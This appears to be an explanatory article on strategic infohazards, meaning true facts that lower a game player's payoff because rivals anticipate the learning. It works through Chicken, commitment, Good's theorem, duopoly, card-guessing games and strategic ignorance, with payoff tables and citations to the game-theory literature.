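# How learning a fact can cost a reasoning agent its strategic advantage

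## What does it mean for a fact to cost an agent strategic advantage?

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other decision makers choose. Its "agents" or "players" may be people, firms, governments or computer programs, as long as they have aims and act on them. Agents normally do better the more they know. Sometimes they do worse, because other players can foresee what an agent is about to learn, work out how it will react, and set things up to profit from that reaction. A *strategic infohazard* is a true fact that lowers an agent's expected payoff when the agent learns it, because of how other agents respond to, or anticipate, the learning.

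### Chicken

The usual example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers, Alice and Bob, race towards each other down the middle of a road, and each can dare (keep going straight) or swerve. A *payoff* is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In the version below, the highest payoff either driver can get is 0.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice swerves** | Alice −0.5, Bob −0.5 | Alice −1, Bob 0 |
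| **Alice dares** | Alice 0, Bob −1 | Alice −10, Bob −10 |

An agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the highest payoff against a given action by the other agent. If Bob swerves, Alice's best response is to dare, which gives her 0 instead of −0.5. If Bob dares, her best response is to swerve, which gives her −1 instead of −10. The same is true with their roles reversed.

Normally, though, Alice must act without knowing what Bob will do. She has only a *prior*, the probabilities she holds before she learns the information in question. Suppose her prior gives probability *p* to Bob's daring. Her *expected payoff* from an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. This is −10*p* if she dares and −0.5 − 0.5*p* if she swerves. The two are equal at *p* = 1/19, a little over 5 percent. She should dare if *p* is below that and swerve if it is above.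 Bob can therefore give her reason to swerve by raising her estimate to one in ten, without convincing her that he will go straight.

An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to everyone else's. John Nash suggested it in 1951 as a general solution for games (Myerson 2009, *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*). Chicken has three equilibria: Alice dares and Bob swerves, Bob dares and Alice swerves, or each dares at random one time in nineteen, with an expected payoff of about −0.53 each. The payoffs in the table don't determine which of these the drivers will play, but what the drivers do before they meet might.

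Suppose Bob pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window where Alice can see. He has made a *commitment*, a choice of future behaviour that he cannot later revise. Alice now knows that he will go straight, so she swerves and gets −1, and Bob gets 0. She made no mistake. Once Bob had thrown the wheel, seeing it even helped her, since she might otherwise have driven on and got −10. She lost because Bob expected her to see the wheel and react sensibly, which is why he threw it. If he had seen that she was blindfolded, throwing it would have gained him nothing and left him unable to avoid a crash.

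How much did her eyesight cost her? The *value of information* is the expected payoff with a piece of information minus the expected payoff without it. With sight, Alice gets −1. Without it, everything hangs on which equilibrium the drivers would have reached. If both would have left it to chance, she would have expected −0.53, and the value of seeing is about −0.47. If the blindfold would have convinced Bob that she was never going to swerve, she would have had 0, and the value is −1. If Bob would have dared and Alice swerved anyway, seeing cost her nothing. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, treat this as a general difficulty: where a game has several equilibria, someone has to decide which "before" to compare with which "after". (A lone decision maker has no such trouble, and free information never lowers her expected payoff.)

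A game without that ambiguity comes from Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*. Here the fact concerns the state of the world, and the opponent's move stays hidden. The world is in state A or state B with equal probability. A defender may guess the state or decline to guess, while an attacker chooses left or right. A wrong guess costs the defender 10 whatever the attacker does, and the other payoffs are these:

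| | Attacker goes left | Attacker goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guesses correctly** | Defender 2, attacker 1 | Defender 4, attacker 0 |
| **Defender declines** | Defender 1, attacker 0 | Defender 3, attacker 1 |

A defender who does not know the state declines to guess, because a blind guess is wrong half the time. The attacker therefore goes right, and the defender gets 3. Now suppose the defender has an AI adviser that knows the state and can tell her privately, and the attacker knows that the adviser exists. A correct guess earns her one point more than declining, whether the attacker goes left or right, so she will certainly use what she hears. The attacker foresees this and goes left, and the defender gets 2. The attacker never learns the state and only needs to know that the defender will learn it.

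### Policies and predictors

Strictly speaking, Bob's trick did not need a steering wheel. It needed him to foresee what Alice would do on learning that he was going straight. A *policy* is a rule that states what an agent will do for each thing it might learn, and a *predictor* is an agent that forecasts another's policy and acts on the forecast. In 2023 Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, set up Chicken in exactly this form. A perfect predictor moves first, choosing its best response to the policy it foresees, and Alice sees that move before she makes her own. Put Bob in the predictor's seat. Alice can see only one of two things, Bob daring or Bob swerving, which leaves her four policies. With the Chicken payoffs above, they turn out like this:

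| Alice's policy | What Bob does on foreseeing it | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve whatever he does | Dares | −1 |
| Swerve if he dares, dare if he swerves | Dares | −1 |
| Copy him | Swerves | −0.5 |
| Dare whatever he does | Swerves | 0 |

The policy in the second row has Alice respond optimally to whatever she sees, but it ties for last. She wins with the policy of daring whatever Bob does. This is odd because if Bob did dare, she would be better off swerving. The winning policy would still have her dare, but it also keeps Bob from daring, so the situation never arises. *Open-minded updatelessness* likens this to Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about an agent facing a predictor.

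An *updateful* agent updates its probabilities on what it learns, then picks the action that looks best under them. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, whatever it has since learned. If Alice is updateful, she swerves when she sees Bob dare, so Bob dares. If she is updateless and started out confident that Bob could predict her, she dares regardless, and Bob swerves.

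Alice's confidence that Bob is a predictor matters here. Let *e* be the probability, by Alice's prior, that Bob is not a predictor and will go straight no matter what. Always daring then has an expected payoff of −10*e*, while the updateful policy has a certain payoff of −1, so daring is better only if *e* is below one in ten. If an updateless Alice was wrongly confident that Bob was a predictor, she will go straight and crash even though she sees him coming and knows he won't turn.

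### Schelling on commitment

Thomas Schelling's classic *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) looks at the same transaction from Bob's side. Schelling argues that a bargainer can gain by giving up options, and writes that "weakness is often strength". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. His claim that he won't pay more is now true, and a seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale has to accept that price.

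The bet works only if the seller finds out about it. In Schelling's account, a commitment that the other side cannot see gives up flexibility for nothing. He borrows the accident-law doctrine of the "last clear chance", which recognises that two parties to an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. A commitment leaves the last clear chance with the other party, who must understand that she has it, so Bob's commitment depends on Alice knowing about it. For example, if one driver speeds up until he cannot stop, the other has to yield, provided she realises what he has done.

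Being hard to inform can therefore be an advantage, as several of Schelling's examples show. A bargainer has an edge if no message can reach him and his opponent knows it, because news of the opponent's commitment cannot deter him from making his own. A racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Schelling even suggests, as a "perhaps impractical suggestion", a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that the kidnapper has nobody to send a ransom demand to. Being out of town helps only before the other side has committed itself to a threat, not once the threat is binding and the messenger is on the way.

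Obstinacy and dullness can give an agent the same advantage as ignorance. Schelling remarks that a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. When binding promises are freely available and each side knows the other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. Kokotajlo later extended this contest to artificial agents in *The Commitment Races problem*. Most of this is advice for the person who commits, but it also implies that information can have negative value for the person who learns of the commitment, a point Mattsson and colleagues credit to Schelling.

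### A place among information hazards

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), includes this corollary in a much larger catalogue of information hazards, which he defines as risks that arise from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classifies these hazards both by the form the information takes and by the kind of damage it does. One of the "adversarial risks" is the *commitment hazard*, the risk that obtaining some information will weaken one's ability to commit credibly to a course of action.

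One of his illustrations is a game theorist who plays Chicken in a blindfold. The driver cannot judge the distance between the cars and so cannot reliably swerve at the last moment, which leads a rational opponent to give way. Another is blackmail, where the blackmailer has no power over the victim until the victim learns of the compromising material and the threat to use it.

In Bostrom's subtlest case, an agent loses an advantage by learning about itself. A nuclear power may threaten to start a crisis that could escalate, and the threat may work because nobody, including the power itself, is sure what it would do in the crisis. Suppose the power finds out, and its rival knows this but doesn't know the answer. The rival can reason that a power that knew it would launch its weapons would be less inclined to risk a crisis. A threat to start one therefore suggests that the power knows it would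 hold back, so the rival is less likely to yield.

Commitment hazard is the category in Bostrom's catalogue closest to a strategic infohazard, but the two are not quite the same. Bostrom allows for commitment hazards that involve a single agent, which are not strategic infohazards because no one else is there to respond. Some of his other categories partly overlap with strategic infohazards. His "knowing-too-much hazard" covers people whom others attack because of what they know, such as those who found Stalin's wife dead in 1932 and knew that the official cause, appendicitis, was false. Under "information asymmetry hazard" he imagines a health insurance market where genetic tests are very informative but the law keeps the results from insurers. Insurers expect high-risk customers to buy more cover, so they raise premiums, low-risk customers leave, and in an extreme case the market collapses.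 Buyers and sellers might all have been better off if nobody had taken the test. In both examples the learner loses because of how other people respond to the learning, even though nobody's commitment is at stake.

What Alice learned about the steering wheel was true and complete, and it hurt her because she drew the right conclusion from it, as Bob had counted on her to do. Much of what people ordinarily call dangerous knowledge does harm in other ways. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is dangerous because of what someone could build with it, and whoever learns it need not be the one who suffers. Distressing truths can hurt people even if no one reacts to their having learned them. Bostrom describes a dying mother who may or may not hear in time that her son has been killed in a war, news that would make her last days miserable. Misleading half-truths and errors of reasoning are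 also different from Alice's case. In one experiment Bostrom cites, people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa, and those who had seen a larger number gave larger estimates. Better reasoning would have protected them, but it would not have protected Alice.

### Two apparent repairs

If knowing the fact hurts Alice, she might try to stop knowing it. She could have the memory wiped and return to the state she was in before she looked. Or she could keep the knowledge but behave exactly as she would have if she had never found out.

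Both ideas appear in the formal literature. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) describes a game in which one player's cheap access to information drives the opponent to a safer strategy, which protects the opponent from exploitation and leaves the informed player worse off. The informed player would prefer not to have the information, or to be able to commit to ignoring it, so that the opponent would return to riskier moves. For Alice, ignoring the information would mean seeing the steering wheel in the road and still driving straight on.

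## Why does free information never hurt a lone decision maker but sometimes hurt a player in a game?

A card lies face down, as likely to be red as black. A guesser gets 6 for naming its colour correctly and nothing otherwise, so a blind guess is worth 3 on average. A free look at the face raises that average to 6, while a look at the back, if all backs are alike, leaves it at 3. No look can lower the average below 3, because she can still make whatever guess she would have made without looking.

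Philosophers call the general result Good's theorem, after the statistician I. J. Good. The proof takes a few lines. Let *e* be a signal the agent might receive, P(*e*) the prior probability of that signal, and V(*a*, *e*) the expected payoff of action *a* when the signal is *e*. An agent who acts blind has to take the same action whatever the signal would have been, so the best she can get is

max over *a* of [ Σ P(*e*) V(*a*, *e*) ].

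An agent who sees the signal first can choose afresh each time, and expects

Σ P(*e*) [ max over *a* of V(*a*, *e*) ].

Let *a*\* be the best action the agent can choose without seeing the signal. After any signal, the agent can still choose *a*\*, so its best action is at least as good as *a*\*. Because this holds for every signal, it also holds on average, so the expected payoff with the signal is at least as large as the expected payoff without it. The two are equal, and the signal is useless, only when a single action is best after every signal.

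Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the signals a decision maker might receive to States under a tax policy. Suppose a government wants the highest total net income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each State separately. Picking the best regime for each State can't produce a lower total than imposing one regime on all of them.

Good published his proof in 1967, in a three-page note answering A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and lists other forerunners, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey that came to light in 1986.

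In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of data is better than another for every purpose. He called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the statistician achieve anything the other would let her achieve. He proved that this holds whenever she could imitate the second experiment by adding noise to the result of the first, an operation now called garbling. The converse is also true for problems with finitely many possibilities. A lone agent therefore never benefits from having her signals garbled.

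### The assumption that games break

Good's proof is valid, but "never" is a little too strong even for a lone agent, because she must revise her probabilities correctly, maximise expected payoff, and be able to tell which signal she has received. Ahmed and Salow describe an agent who glances at an unmarked clock with one hand and sixty possible positions. The glance only narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. She can buy a bet on "odd" or a bet on "even", each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so she buys "even" and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so she would have done better not to look. Ahmed and Salow concede that philosophers dispute this account of perception. The clock is also not a strategic infohazard, because no other player is involved.

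Getting information can also change the available payoffs. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz gives the example of a reader who learns from a plot summary who the villain is, which spoils the crime novel she was about to enjoy. In another of his cases, a predictor fills boxes with money according to whether it predicts the agent will look out of the window.

Ahmed and Salow explicitly require that making the observation not affect any event on which the success of the agent's actions depends. The novel and the boxes both violate this condition. In the proof, the condition lets V(*a*, *e*) be the same number in both formulas, because the informed agent acts in the same world that the blind agent would have acted in.

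An agent who looks at a card on a table can safely assume that looking won't change the situation she faces. She often can't assume this when she has an opponent, because her success depends partly on his behaviour, and he may behave differently if he knows that she is going to look. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* similarly treats competitors as part of the environment and notes that an experiment on nature may change what they do.

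### A card game for two

Adding a second player turns the guessing problem into a game. Player 1 guesses the colour aloud, then Player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets 2, whether or not they are right. If the guesses differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) uses this game, which it credits to Bruno Bassan and colleagues, to show that information can hurt every player at once.

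Suppose first that neither player has seen the card. Player 2 then learns nothing from Player 1's guess. If she repeats it, she gets 2 for certain, and if she says the opposite, she has an even chance of winning 6, an expected payoff of 3. So she says the opposite, one of them wins 6, and each has an expected payoff of 3.

Now suppose Player 1 sees the card before he guesses, and Player 2 knows that he has seen it. If she expects him to name the true colour, she repeats his guess, because contradicting him would get her nothing. Each then gets 2.

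Player 1 cannot do better by lying. If Player 2 repeats his guess, he gets 2 whether it was true or false. If she contradicts him, he gets 6 for telling the truth and nothing for lying. She would contradict him only if she thought he lied more than a third of the time, but if there were any chance of her contradicting him, he would strictly prefer to tell the truth. So in every equilibrium she repeats his guess and each of them gets 2. By the ordinary measure, the value of the information to Player 1 is therefore −1, whichever equilibria are compared. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to comparing equilibria of two different games at all.

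The learning here is *overt*, meaning the other side knows about it. If he had looked secretly, she would have kept contradicting him. Player 2 also loses a point as a result of his learning, although she only drew a correct inference, so both players would prefer that the card stay face down.

The effect of the information depends on who sees the card. If Player 2 alone sees it, Player 1 still has to guess blind and will be right half the time. When he is right, she makes the same guess and each gets 2, and when he is wrong, she guesses correctly and gets 6. She now expects 4 instead of 3, while he expects 1. Because she guesses last and he cannot adjust to what she knows, she is in the same position as a lone guesser, and Good's theorem applies.

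### Two firms

The standard economic example has two firms selling the same product. Suppose the price is 12 minus their total output and production costs nothing. If the other firm produces *q*, a firm's best response is to produce (12 − *q*)/2. When each firm chooses without seeing the other's output, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 4. The price is then 4, and each firm earns 16.

Next, suppose one firm (the leader) chooses first and the other (the follower) sees its output before choosing. As Bertschinger and colleagues point out, only the follower's information has changed, since choosing first without being seen is strategically the same as choosing at the same time. The leader can work out that if it produces *q*, the follower will produce (12 − *q*)/2, and the price will also be (12 − *q*)/2. The leader's profit is then *q*(12 − *q*)/2, which is largest at *q* = 6. The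 follower produces 3, the price drops to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9.

If the follower could not see the leader's output, producing 6 would have been a mistake. She would have stayed at 4, the price would have been 2, and the leader would have earned only 12. Producing 6 pays only because she will see it and cut back. She might wish to announce that she will produce 4 regardless. But once the leader has put 6 on the market, she earns 8 by sticking to 4 and 9 by cutting back to 3, so Bertschinger and colleagues conclude that she cannot credibly ignore what she sees.

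We can split the follower's loss of 7 into two steps. In the first, the rival adjusts to the fact that she will look, while she keeps acting as before. In the second, she uses what she has learned. The same split works for Player 1 in the card game and for the defender in the previous section whose adviser knew the state of the world.

| | Before | Rival adjusts, agent acts as before | Agent also uses the information |
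|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 in the card game | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Follower in the duopoly | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Defender with an adviser | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The step from the middle column to the last can never lower the payoff because, as Good pointed out, the old action is still available. Any loss comes from the step from the first column to the middle one, which his theorem does not cover. Information hurts a player when the loss from the first step is larger than the gain from the second.

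### When more information is safe

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *I Don't Want to Know!*, use examples to show that information can have nearly every combination of effects on two players. It may benefit both, only the player who receives it, or only the player who doesn't, or it may harm both. They find one exception. In *zero-sum* games, where whatever one player gains the other loses, information never hurts the player who receives it.

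In a zero-sum game with finitely many actions, a player's equilibrium strategy secures the equilibrium payoff on average no matter what the opponent does. Even if the opponent adjusts when the player gets extra information, the old strategy still secures the old payoff, so the table's middle column cannot fall below the first. The duopoly offers no such guarantee. The follower's payoff of 16 depended on the leader producing 4, and the leader could change its output once it had a reason to. Similarly, Player 1's expected payoff of 3 in the card game depended on Player 2's willingness to contradict him.

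The protection applies when one player receives information and the other learns nothing new about the state of the world. Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*, show that information given to both players can still hurt one of them. In their example, each player chooses left or right, and Player 2 pays Player 1 one point if both go left. In one of two equally likely states, Player 2 also pays a point if both go right. If neither player knows the state, Player 1 can expect 1/3 of a point. If only Player 1 knows it, he can expect 1/2, even though Player 2 is aware that he knows. If both know it, he gets 1/4, because Player 2 always goes right in the state where right-right pays nothing. Player 1 loses here because his opponent has learned something, and he would get the same 1/4 if Player 2 alone knew the state.

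Marcin Pęski worked out exactly when one distribution of information is better for a player than another across all zero-sum games with finitely many signals and actions. Roughly, the player has to know more or the opponent has to know less, where knowing less means, in Blackwell's sense, having a noisier version of the same signal. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend the result to a broad class of games with infinitely many possibilities.

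Bassan and colleagues add that the players must share the same beliefs. Two people who disagree about a horse's chances can each expect to profit from a bet with the other, even though the bet only moves money between them. Early news of the result would take away their chance to make that bet.

Outside zero-sum games, the easiest cases to find where information does no harm are those in which the players' interests coincide. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, consider games in which, given the information available, one outcome is best for every player. They describe such games as having a unique Pareto payoff profile. A payoff profile lists what each player gets, and it is Pareto efficient if nobody could get more without somebody else getting less. They prove that the best outcome is then an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with coarser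 information gives any player more.

The card game fails this test because Player 1's best result is to win 6 and leave Player 2 with nothing. It would pass if the players agreed beforehand to split their winnings. Each could then get at most 3, by guessing differently from the other. Player 2 would therefore contradict Player 1 whether or not Player 1 had seen the card, so looking at it would do no harm.

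*Positive value of information in games* shows a partial converse. If the feasible payoffs have no such common best point, then in some game with those payoffs a player is better off when there is less information, though this need not be true of every such game. The positive result guarantees that the good equilibrium exists, but not that players will reach it when there are others. According to the 1997 paper, players may have reason to refuse information even in coordination games, where one would expect public information to help.

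Bertschinger and colleagues reach a more general conclusion by studying very small changes to the parameters that set how noisy each signal in a game is. Such a change alters both the amount of information a player has, *f*, and her equilibrium payoff, *V*. The *marginal value of information* for a given change is the change in *V* divided by the change in *f*. If there are at least two parameters, the direction that increases *f* fastest is hardly ever the direction that increases *V* fastest. Whenever those directions differ, some change raises *f* and lowers *V*. So generically, meaning in all but exceptional cases, a game can have a negative marginal value of information unless something restricts which changes are allowed. They also give conditions under which a change leaves every player with less information and a higher payoff.

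The restriction matters because without it the geometry applies just as well to a lone decision maker. The number of bits a signal carries doesn't measure how useful they are. A thermometer that is finely graded on warm days but useless near freezing may carry more bits about the temperature than a plain frost alarm, and still be less useful to a farmer with seedlings to protect. Adding noise to the thermometer's readings can't reproduce the alarm's signal, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule out a loss from replacing the alarm with the thermometer. The result therefore shows how easily more information can accompany a lower payoff, but it is weaker evidence about how often a rival's reaction causes the loss. The duopoly is better evidence on that point because the follower goes from seeing nothing to seeing everything.

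### Better informed and still behind

A player who knows more than a rival can earn less than the rival even when the extra knowledge did no harm. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study two investors whose project succeeds more easily if both take part. An investor who stays out gets 0. If both invest, each gets *θ*, which measures how good conditions are, and an investor who goes in alone gets *θ* − 1. Conditions are equally likely to be bad (*θ* = −1), middling or excellent (*θ* = 2). The middling value of *θ* can be anything between 1/2 and 1, and this example uses 3/4.

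Player 1 knows *θ* exactly. Player 2 gets only a signal, which is always "bad" when conditions are bad, always "good" when they are excellent, and equally likely to be either when they are middling.

Player 2's best strategy is to follow her signal, whatever Player 1 does. After a bad signal, conditions are bad with probability 2/3, and investing loses money on average even if Player 1 also invests. After a good signal, conditions are excellent with probability 2/3, and investing makes money on average even if he stays out. Player 1 stays out when conditions are bad and invests when they are excellent. In middling conditions, he knows that she is equally likely to invest or not, so investing earns him either 3/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, an average of 1/4, which is better than staying out.

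The players' payoffs differ only when conditions are middling. Player 1 then averages 1/4, and Player 2 averages 3/8. Player 2 gets 3/4 when her signal is good, because she can count on Player 1 to invest, and nothing when it is bad. Player 1 always invests, but half the time he invests alone. He has no uncertainty about the economic facts (*fundamental uncertainty*), but much about what she will do (*strategic uncertainty*), because her information is poor.

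Awaya and Krishna prove that the ranking still holds when *θ* is normally distributed. Player 2's signal must switch sharply from mostly bad to mostly good at some cut-off, and *θ* must vary widely enough for the game to have only one equilibrium. If the cut-off is between 1/2 and 1, Player 1 invests too readily near it and the poorly informed player earns more. If it is below 1/2, Player 1 becomes more cautious than Player 2 and, with a sharp enough signal, the better informed player earns more.

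They note that their result compares two players and does not measure what information is worth to either. If Player 1 did not know *θ* in the three-state game, Player 2 would still follow her signal, and his best strategy would be to invest every time, for an average payoff of about 0.08. Knowing *θ*, he averages 0.75. His knowledge is worth roughly two thirds of a point to him, so it is not a strategic infohazard, even though Player 2 averages about 0.79. If he also saw her signal, he could stay out whenever she was going to, and would average as much as she does.

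## Does the harm come from knowing, or from being known to know?

When Player 1 looked at the card in the guessing game, he learned its colour, and Player 2 learned that he knew it. His expected payoff fell from 3 to 2, but we can't tell from those two numbers which change caused the drop.

This kind of problem is why Neyman objects to comparing equilibria of two different games. He argues that the two situations should be treated as parts of one larger game. He proves that if one player's information becomes finer in that larger game and nobody else's changes, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium.

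For the card game, the larger game could begin with a lottery that decides whether Player 1 sees the card. Player 2 knows the odds but not the result, so she has to reply to a given guess in the same way whether or not he has seen the card. His looking doesn't change her strategy, just as it wouldn't change the card if he were guessing alone, so Good's proof applies and looking can't hurt him.

The theorem covers only cases in which nobody else's information changes. Player 2 must learn nothing about the card or about whether Player 1 has seen it. If she hears him lift the corner, her information has changed too, and the theorem no longer applies. In *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) therefore take Neyman's point to be that a player might refuse information because the others would know he was receiving it.

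The ordinary comparison is still valid when a player can't learn something without her opponent knowing. In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu describes a player who first chooses whether to enter a game informed or uninformed. This is also a single game, yet she does better by entering uninformed. Her opponent knows which she chose, so she should expect his play to depend on it. This doesn't contradict Neyman, because the opponent's information changes with hers. Neyman's theorem concerns the value of her knowledge alone, while the ordinary comparison also includes the effect of her opponent knowing that she has it.

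### Secret knowledge and false suspicion

If Player 1 peeks without Player 2 knowing, she still contradicts his guess, so he gets 6 and she gets nothing. Learning the fact secretly is worth 3 to him, whereas learning it openly was worth −1.

Now suppose Player 2 thinks there is a probability *p* that Player 1 has peeked. She expects him to name the true colour if he has and a random colour if he hasn't. If she contradicts him, she wins 6 only when he hasn't peeked and guesses wrong, so her expected payoff is 6 × (1 − *p*) × 1/2 = 3(1 − *p*). Copying him earns her 2. She therefore copies him when *p* is above 1/3, and Player 1 then gets 2 even if he hasn't peeked.

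| Player 2's estimate that he peeked | Her reply | Player 1's payoff if he didn't peek | Player 1's payoff if he did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Contradicts him | 3 on average | 6 |
| Above 1/3 | Copies him | 2 | 2 |

For a given level of suspicion, peeking never lowers Player 1's payoff, which follows from Neyman's theorem. Suspicion lowers his payoff whether or not he peeked, and if he didn't, he loses exactly as much as he would have by looking openly. Bassan and colleagues see "neither a pathology nor a paradox" in such cases, because the outcome of a game depends on what the players know about each other's knowledge.

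If peeking is free and undetectable, Player 1 can't stay below the threshold by promising not to peek. He never loses by peeking, and Player 2 can work that out, so she should assume that he has peeked, and he ends up with 2.

Oddly, he does better if peeking carries a penalty. Let the penalty be *c*, between 0 and 3. In equilibrium he peeks one time in three, which leaves her indifferent between copying and contradicting him. She contradicts him with probability *c*/3, so she bets against him more often as the penalty rises. His expected payoff, after any penalties, is 2 + *c*/3.

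Being known to know can also shrink a gain without turning it into a loss. *The Value of Information in Strictly Competitive Situations* (Ponssard, 1974) describes two firms that divide a fixed total, which is equally likely to be 6 (a bad market) or 9 (a good one). One firm, the price leader, sets a high or low price, and its rival sees that price before setting its own. If neither firm knows which market it is in, the rival does best by setting the opposite price, and the leader expects 3.5.

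A leader who secretly knew whether the market was good or bad would set a low price in a good market and a high price in a bad one, and would earn 4.5 on average. If the rival knows that the leader knows, it can infer the state of the market from the leader's price, and the leader's average under this plan drops back to 3.5. The leader can keep part of the gain by randomizing. In Ponssard's solution, the leader sets the low price with probability 8/11 in a good market and 2/11 in a bad one, and earns about 4.05 on average. The market study is therefore worth 1 if it is secret, about 0.55 if the rival knows about it, and nothing if the rival also learns the result.

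Liu found that even secret learning can hurt an agent who has a range of probabilities instead of a single number and judges each action by its worst expected payoff within that range. Learning something can widen the range, an effect called dilation. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and tells the agent only that it landed heads if and only if another claim is true, and that claim's probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. Her probability of heads then goes from 1/2 to that same range. In Liu's example, dilation makes a player prefer less information even when the opponent never finds out what she learned. This harm doesn't depend on the opponent's response, so it isn't a strategic infohazard, but it shows that Neyman's result depends on agents having precise probabilities.

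### Making ignorance visible

If an agent is harmed because others think she knows something, she would like to prove that she doesn't. Taneva and Wiseman (2021), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study agents who can do this. Before the game begins, each player publicly and irrevocably chooses whether to look at a private signal.

In the paper's opening example, a government agency needs one of two internet systems but lacks the expertise to tell which, so it offers bidders a report on its operations that would let them work it out. A small company can invest in either system before the auction, or invest in neither and bid high. A large company won't build anything special for the agency and only chooses between a high and a low bid.

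If both companies read the report, the small one invests in the right system whatever its rival does. The large one responds with a low bid, and the small company gets 1. If the large company can see that the small one hasn't read the report, the small company gets 2. Investing without knowing which system is right is a bad gamble, so the small company invests in nothing, and the large one can safely bid high. The small company could prove its ignorance by submitting its bid before the report comes out. This hurts the agency, which wanted two low bids and the right system.

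The same payoffs also show what happens when the large company is mistaken about its rival:

| Small company's payoff | Large company thinks it hasn't read the report | Large company thinks it has |
|---|---|---|
| **Hasn't read it** | 2 | 0 |
| **Has read it** | 3 | 1 |

Reading the report raises the small company's payoff by 1, whatever its rival believes, but being thought to have read it lowers that payoff by 2. The small company does worst when it hasn't read the report but its rival thinks it has, because it then faces a low bid without the right technology to compete. The large company bids low only if it puts the chance that its rival has read the report above 2/3, which is a higher threshold than Player 2's.

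Taneva and Wiseman's argument depends on the large company seeing the small company choose to ignore the report, and on the small company being unable to reverse that choice. If the large company couldn't see the choice, the small company would have no reason not to read the report, and the large company would expect it to do so. Leaving the report in a sealed envelope on the small company's desk is poor evidence of ignorance if the company can open it later.

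The right to refuse information doesn't always benefit those who have it. Whoever supplies the information can redesign it so that players do better by looking than by refusing. The new design can increase the benefit of looking, or it can give the other players information that leads them to act in ways that hurt anyone who refuses. Taneva and Wiseman find cases in which the right to refuse leaves every player worse off than if they had all been required to look.

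A buyer can also gain from knowing only roughly what a good is worth to her, because the seller then finds it harder to choose a price that takes most of her gain. But the seller sets his price based on what he thinks she might have learned, and the two may disagree about that. Libgober (2026), in *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn*, judges the buyer's choice of information by how well it would do under the worst belief within a set distance of the truth. If the good is always worth at least as much to the buyer as to the seller, allowing for such disagreement raises the price, although the buyer still always buys.

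### How clearly must the other side see?

We have asked whether others can see that an agent knows something, and a similar question arises about commitments. Throwing away his steering wheel worked for Bob because Alice saw it, and he knew she would. What if she sees the road well but not perfectly?

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the observation can remove the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs:

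| | Follower yields | Follower resists |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is aggressive** | Leader 5, follower 2 | Leader 3, follower 1 |
| **Leader is moderate** | Leader 6, follower 3 | Leader 4, follower 4 |

When the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader does better by being moderate whatever the follower does, so she resists and each gets 4. If he moves first and she sees his move perfectly, he can be aggressive and she will yield. He then gets 5 and she gets 2, which is 2 less than she gets when they choose at the same time.

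Now suppose she sees the wrong move 1 percent of the time. If she is certain the leader will be aggressive, she will treat any sign of moderation as a mistake and yield anyway. But then he would rather be moderate and get 6, so her certainty can't be right. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one in which he is moderate and she resists whatever she sees. Both get 4, as they would if she couldn't see his move at all.

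van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that this depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. With 1 percent noise, there is one in which the leader is aggressive 99 percent of the time. The follower yields if she sees aggression, and if she sees moderation she yields a little less than half the time. This leaves her doubtful enough about a moderate signal to make the leader indifferent between his two moves. He gets about 4.99 and she gets about 2.01, so her slightly blurred vision has gained her almost nothing. Turocy finds an equilibrium of this kind as long as the signal is right at least three quarters of the time, and also a third equilibrium in which the leader is rarely aggressive.

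*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows a similar result for other games. Except in special cases, when the noise is small, rational players can still come close to at least one outcome they could reach with perfect observation. The result doesn't establish which equilibrium they will reach.

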